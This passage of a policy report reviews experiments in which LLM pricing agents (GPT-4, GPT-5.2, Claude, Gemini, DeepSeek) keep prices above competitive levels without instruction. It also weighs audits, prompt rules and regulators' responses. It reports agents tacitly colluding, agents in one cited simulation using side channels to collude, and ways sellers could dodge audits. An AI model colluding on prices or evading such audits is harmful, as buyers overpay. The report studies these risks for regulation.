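Simulations with LLMs could contribute to that programme. Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann ran one, published by the research project and journal Stanford Computational Antitrust. Their agents also kept prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. The researchers present their method as a way to detect the conditions that foster collusion.

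Nobody can find an LLM's pricing strategy by reading its code, because the price depends on the model, the prompt, the recent prices and the plans that the agent rewrites every period. An examiner would have to test how the agent behaves, which is easier with an LLM than with a person. The examiner could return the agent to an earlier period, as Fish and colleagues did, insert a deep price cut by the rival and see how the agent responds, as many times as necessary.

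The GPT-4 agents might well pass such a test. Their measured response to a rival's price cut was weaker than an ordinary competitive response. Unless they react much more sharply to deep cuts than to small ones, an examiner would find little punishment, even in P1 agents whose profits are close to the monopoly level. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) also notes that anyone can easily copy or modify an AI agent. A seller whose agent failed the test could change a few words of the prompt and present it as a new one.

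### An audit of pricing data

Hartline, Long and Zhang, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, set strategy aside and look at results. Their auditor takes a seller's pricing data and asks, for each price the seller charged, whether some other price would have earned more on the same occasions. The average profit the seller missed is its calibrated regret,

$$R = \max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\pi_t\big(\sigma(p_t)\big) - \pi_t(p_t)\Big]$$

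where $\sigma$ is a rule that replaces each price with another, and $\pi_t(p)$ is what the seller would have earned in period $t$ at price $p$, given what its rivals charged. A seller that adapts well to its market has little regret and passes.

In the example market, two firms at the competitive price have no regret. Two firms at 1.92 each have a regret of at least 6.75 per period, because either could have earned 40.5 instead of 33.75 by charging 1.60. They would fail the audit whether their agents feared a price war or had never discovered that undercutting is profitable. The audit suits LLMs better than Harrington's ban does, because the auditor doesn't need to understand the agent.

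The audit needs data on prices that the seller did not usually charge. An agent that settles at 1.92 leaves little evidence of how much it would have sold at 1.60, so sellers would have to keep trying other prices to pass. They could also cheat by overstating their costs. If the product cost 1.53 to make instead of 1, a price of 1.92 would be a competitive response to a rival at 1.92, so the auditor would need a reliable way to check costs.

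The audit raises a greater legal difficulty because it treats a failure to undercut as the offence. A shopkeeper can legally keep her price at 1.92 because she expects her rival to match any cut, but the audit would forbid her software from doing the same. Legislators would have to explain why the rule should be stricter for software, and decide what happens when a person approves each price the software suggests.

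### Keeping rivals' prices out of the prompt

A simpler rule would prohibit sellers from giving an agent their competitors' prices, so that the agent could not punish a price cut. A court could check the prompt, but Breyer's objection to ordering firms to ignore their competitors still applies. Shops compete partly by reading the prices their rivals post publicly online. A seller that couldn't see a rival's price cut would be slow to cut its own price in response, and buyers would be worse off.

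The rule would also be easy to defeat. If firm 2 cut its price from 1.92 to 1.60 in the example market, firm 1's sales would fall from about 37 to about 19 in the same period. Firm 1's agent could guess the reason, and if it knew the demand formula, it could calculate firm 2's price exactly. A merchant could also check the competitor's website and adjust the agent's instructions by hand.

### How regulators and the press responded

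The paper has received little press coverage. Fish's website lists coverage by the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the Capitol Forum (a subscription news service) and the TechREG Chronicle. The idea that prompts might matter to antitrust has spread a little further. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, published by Tech Policy Press, raises it, citing experiments in which LLM agents learned to coordinate on shared tasks.

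Competition authorities have shown more interest. The authors presented the work at the European Commission's cartel seminar, whose participants they thank in the August 2026 version of the paper. On 4 March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published a blog post, *AI and collusion*, that cites the paper as evidence that LLM pricing agents may be prone to collusion and that prompts affect the outcome. It also cites Keppo and colleagues, who found that a larger and more varied set of agents reduces the risk, which fits the result with the third seller.

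The CMA warns businesses that a traditional audit of an algorithm might not be enough. It suggests that they stress-test their prompts and consider adding explicit constraints against collusion. The difference between P1 and P2 supports the first suggestion, since a firm can find out fairly easily how much its prices depend on a phrase. The second has less support. Garra tested a warning, which is not quite the same as a constraint, and prices in most P1 runs stayed above the competitive level. An instruction not to collude may also change little if the LLM takes collusion to mean an agreement with competitors, as ChatGPT's answer in March 2024 suggests.

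The CMA also has a power with no close equivalent in US antitrust law. In a market investigation, it examines whether competition in a whole market is working badly, and it can impose remedies without finding that any firm broke the law. According to the post, this may allow the CMA to deal with coordination without establishing that the firms reached a common understanding, tacit or explicit. That point concerns simpler algorithms that react predictably to rivals, but the same reasoning would cover the merchants who trusted their LLM. The CMA could not fine them after such an investigation, but it could order them to change how they set prices.

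## The view that the simulations say little about real markets

The CMA warns businesses about LLM pricing, but in the same blog post it describes research on algorithmic collusion as a young field with "no overall consensus". Sceptics accept that GPT-4 agents charged high prices in one simulated market, but they doubt that we can infer much from this about real markets.

### A simple market

The GPT-4 experiment had only two firms, whose costs and customers never changed. Real sellers run out of stock and face new competitors and changing supplier prices. Fish and colleagues concede that their setting "does not capture many real-world complexities" and that they studied only one time horizon.

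They did relax two of the assumptions. To make demand uncertain, they let the appeal of buying from neither firm vary at random, and added a line to the prompt warning that the same price might earn different profits on different days. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices stayed above the competitive level, and P1 again led to higher prices than P2. But the shocks were mild. By the demand formula, two firms at the monopoly price would each sell between 34 and 38 units, depending on the shock, but if one cut its price to 1.60, the other's sales would halve. The agents could also see each other's prices, so they never had to guess why sales had fallen. The test therefore does not cover suppliers that negotiate prices in private, who do have to guess.

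The researchers made the firms unequal by raising the quality of one product from 2 to 2.75. In 12 runs with each prompt, both firms still set prices and earned profits above competitive levels, and the better product had the higher price.

High prices also persisted in a market where competition should be much fiercer. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, had LLM agents sell identical products, so that the cheaper seller got every customer and the competitive price was close to cost. Agents set up like those of Fish and colleagues kept prices well above that level. But prices fell almost to cost when the agents saw summaries of their own profits instead of a full price history, could not see the rival's prices, and issued a set of prices with a probability for each every 25 periods instead of one price each period.

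Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices most, though results varied widely over the five runs of each version. These results give sceptics a better argument than the simplicity of the simulations does. Calling an LLM every period is expensive, so a firm that sells cheap goods might choose the set-up that leads to lower product prices just to save money.

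Simple simulations can also miss risks. Fish and colleagues cite a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which LLM agents could communicate by means other than prices, and did so to collude.

### Newer models and longer runs

The main contrary result comes from *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, a post by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues on the blog of Keystone, an economics and technology consultancy. They used the same demand formula and the wording of P1, but replaced GPT-4 with two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and ran each simulation for 3,000 periods instead of 300. In eight runs with each model, the agents tried out different prices and then lowered them towards the competitive level. o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, reached that level in 500 to 700 periods. GPT-4o took longer and sometimes had not reached it by the end.

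Bagaria and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are less likely to charge supracompetitive prices. Their evidence is mostly the eight o3-mini runs, because GPT-4o found the most profitable price in just a third of its runs even when it was the only seller. Fish and colleagues had used a similar test to choose their model, and GPT-4 passed it every time.

The difference in run length may explain much of the disagreement. After 300 periods, when the GPT-4 runs stopped, o3-mini had not reached the competitive price either. How much this matters depends on how often a firm changes its prices. For a seller that reprices hourly, 500 to 700 periods is three or four weeks. For one that reprices daily, it is 16 to 23 months, and buyers would overpay for much of that time. Bagaria and colleagues accept that prices could stay inflated for a while in industries that change them less often.

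In February 2026, Fish and colleagues tested a much newer model, GPT-5.2, which was then OpenAI's flagship. They ran P1 with it 21 times at the "high" reasoning setting.

| | Competitive level | GPT-5.2, median | GPT-5.2, mean | Monopoly level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.72 | 1.79 | 1.92 |
| Profit per firm | 22.29 | 29.19 | 27.19 | 33.75 |

The mean price is about 70% of the way from the lower level to the higher one, and the mean profit about 43%, though the researchers describe both as about halfway. If both firms had charged 1.79 throughout, each would have earned about 32.5, so the agents were not holding a steady high price. In some runs they probably priced above the monopoly level, or the two firms' prices were far apart. Either would reduce the firms' profit without lowering the average price for buyers.

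This result is evidence against the idea that better models compete harder. It does not address the point about time, because these runs also stopped at 300 periods, and Fish and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 with P2.

Results from other models add to the doubt about any simple trend, since an explanation that fits one model's prices may not fit another's. In Garra's full set of 21 P1 runs with DeepSeek-V3.1, prices ended above the competitive level in 16 runs but above the monopoly level in only one. The DeepSeek agents also responded more strongly to a rival's last price under P2 than under P1, while GPT-4 did the reverse.

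### Agents that differ

Competing firms may not use the same prompt. In the 21 runs that set a P1 agent against a P2 agent, both agents charged supracompetitive prices, though the P1 agent charged less than it did against another P1 agent. Because the P2 agent earned more, competition between firms could push them toward the less collusive prompt.

The incentive to switch to P2 is weaker than it looks. The P2 agent beat its rival in the test, but its owner might have earned at least as much by using P1, since two P1 agents together earn close to the monopoly profit. If both firms switched to P2, buyers would still overpay, since two P2 agents earned 28.6 each on average, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price.

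Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied other ways in which agents might differ. They begin with a standard model in which two firms hold a high price until someone notices a cut, and then charge the competitive price for good. A firm keeps to the high price only if it values the next period's profit, relative to this period's, by at least

$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{\pi^{cut} - \pi^{high}}{(\pi^{cut} - \pi^{high}) + \rho\,(\pi^{high} - \pi^{comp})}$$

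where $\pi^{high}$ is its profit at the high price, $\pi^{cut}$ its profit in the period when it undercuts, $\pi^{comp}$ its profit at the competitive price and $\rho$ the chance that its rival notices the cut. With the profits from the worked example (33.75, 40.5 and 22.3), the threshold is 0.37 if the rival always notices and 0.70 if it notices one time in four. Collusion should therefore be harder when one firm is impatient or poorly informed.

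The experimental results were consistent with this. Keppo and colleagues used a small open model from DeepSeek in the same kind of market and ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. Two patient agents charged 1.80 on average. The average fell to 1.62 when the researchers instructed one agent to care only about immediate profit, and to 1.58 when one agent could not see its rival's prices. Pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one made almost no difference, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price.

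An LLM paired with a Q-learning agent never settled on a stable price, and Keppo and colleagues classify this as no collusion. But their test requires the two prices to stay within 5% of each other for 100 periods, so high prices that keep moving would not count as collusion. When the Q-learning agent kept learning during the run, the lower of the two final prices still averaged 1.58.

They also varied the number of sellers and concluded that more sellers break up collusion. However, they measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The table uses their average prices, with competitive and monopoly prices calculated from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

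| Sellers | Competitive price | Average price charged | Monopoly price | Rise above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three agents charged 2.00, exactly the price a single owner of all three firms would have chosen, though sellers might also easily settle on 2.00 because it is a round number. Measured against the right benchmark, the price rise with four sellers is 23% instead of the 11% that Keppo and colleagues report, and with five it is 15% instead of 3%. The 15% is probably too low, because the five-seller runs never settled and the 1.51 used to calculate it is the average of the lowest price on offer at the end. Adding sellers lowers prices, but five were not enough to bring them down to the competitive level.

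A smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is even less reassuring. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. Making one impatient lowered the average to 2.00, and hiding one agent's data lowered it to 2.09, both still above the monopoly price. In other setups the model priced too low. Two impatient agents charged about 1.05, barely above cost, and so did two patient agents whose prompt told them not to collude.

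*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tests mixed markets most directly. Four firms competed for 200 periods, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, and a shortened version of P1. Lee ran each combination 20 times. In the table, 0% means the firms earned the competitive profit and 100% means they earned the monopoly profit. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

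| Models in the market | Average price | Share of the gain from competitive to monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The market with one model of each kind came close to competition, but Gemini and Claude together earned more than either did alone. The GPT firms earned less than the competitive profit because they charged so much that customers stopped buying. A regulator that looked only at profits would mistake the GPT result for competition, although buyers did worse than under a cartel.

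The prices in the first few periods explain much of the pattern. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 periods and then barely changed them. After that, when a rival undercut a Gemini firm, the firm lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time. For Claude firms, the figure was 18%. High prices therefore lasted with little retaliation, which fits the doubt about whether GPT-4's weak responses amounted to punishment.

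Lee used one prompt and set every model to reason as little as possible, so larger models may behave differently. On the main statistical test, none of the differences between a mixed market and its unmixed counterparts remains significant after correction for seven comparisons. The evidence for differences between the unmixed markets is stronger.

### Evidence from firms

Field studies of pricing software exist, including one of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). According to Lee's summary, margins rose where both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. This pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone, because that should help a single adopter too. But the software predates LLM pricing, and the pattern does not show whether the programs learned to keep prices up or people designed them to.

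Adams and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of firms. According to Fish and colleagues, the study found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Most of that period came before commercial LLMs. Markups can also rise without collusion, for example because software gets better at finding customers who will pay more, or because a firm's costs fall.

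Some companies now use generative AI in pricing. Fish and colleagues name the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu. In a much smaller trial, Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude set prices in a real shop. None of these examples shows what happens when two such agents compete. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that LLM pricing was too recent to have produced public data at scale. The two field studies that the CMA listed that March, on German petrol and on Amazon sellers, both concern older software.

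### What the objections mean for regulators and courts

The results on the number of sellers and on access to rivals' prices narrow the concern to markets where a few firms can easily watch each other, such as a town with two petrol stations. Competition authorities already worry about tacit collusion in these markets. A general rule on LLM pricing would also cover a street with twenty cafés. The simulated market is simple, which is a reason for caution about applying the results to markets with private prices or large swings in demand, but not for dismissing the risk elsewhere.

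The differences between models are a stronger argument against a general rule. If Claude and DeepSeek agents behave so differently under the same prompt, a rule for all LLM agents would burden many firms whose software does no harm, and a list of risky models would soon be out of date. Requiring competitors to use different models would not be safe either, given what Gemini and Claude did together. If Keystone's result holds for current models, it would weaken the case for regulating sellers that reprice hourly much more than the case for regulating those that reprice daily or weekly.

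The lack of field evidence is the best reason to hold off on a general rule, since legislators would impose costs on every seller without any measured harm from LLM agents to justify them. It shouldn't rule out investigating a particular market, because an investigation is one way to get the evidence.

The objections matter less in a US court, because even perfect proof that LLM agents raise prices would not prove an agreement. If plaintiffs had other evidence of an agreement, a simulation might help to show how much they overpaid, but the defendants would point out that it used the wrong model, prompt or number of sellers. An expert would do better to rerun the defendants' own agents, with their own prompts and sales records, than to cite results from GPT-4. Even then, the result might not show whom to blame. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini kept prices high but earned less than the Claude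 and DeepSeek firms that priced just below it.
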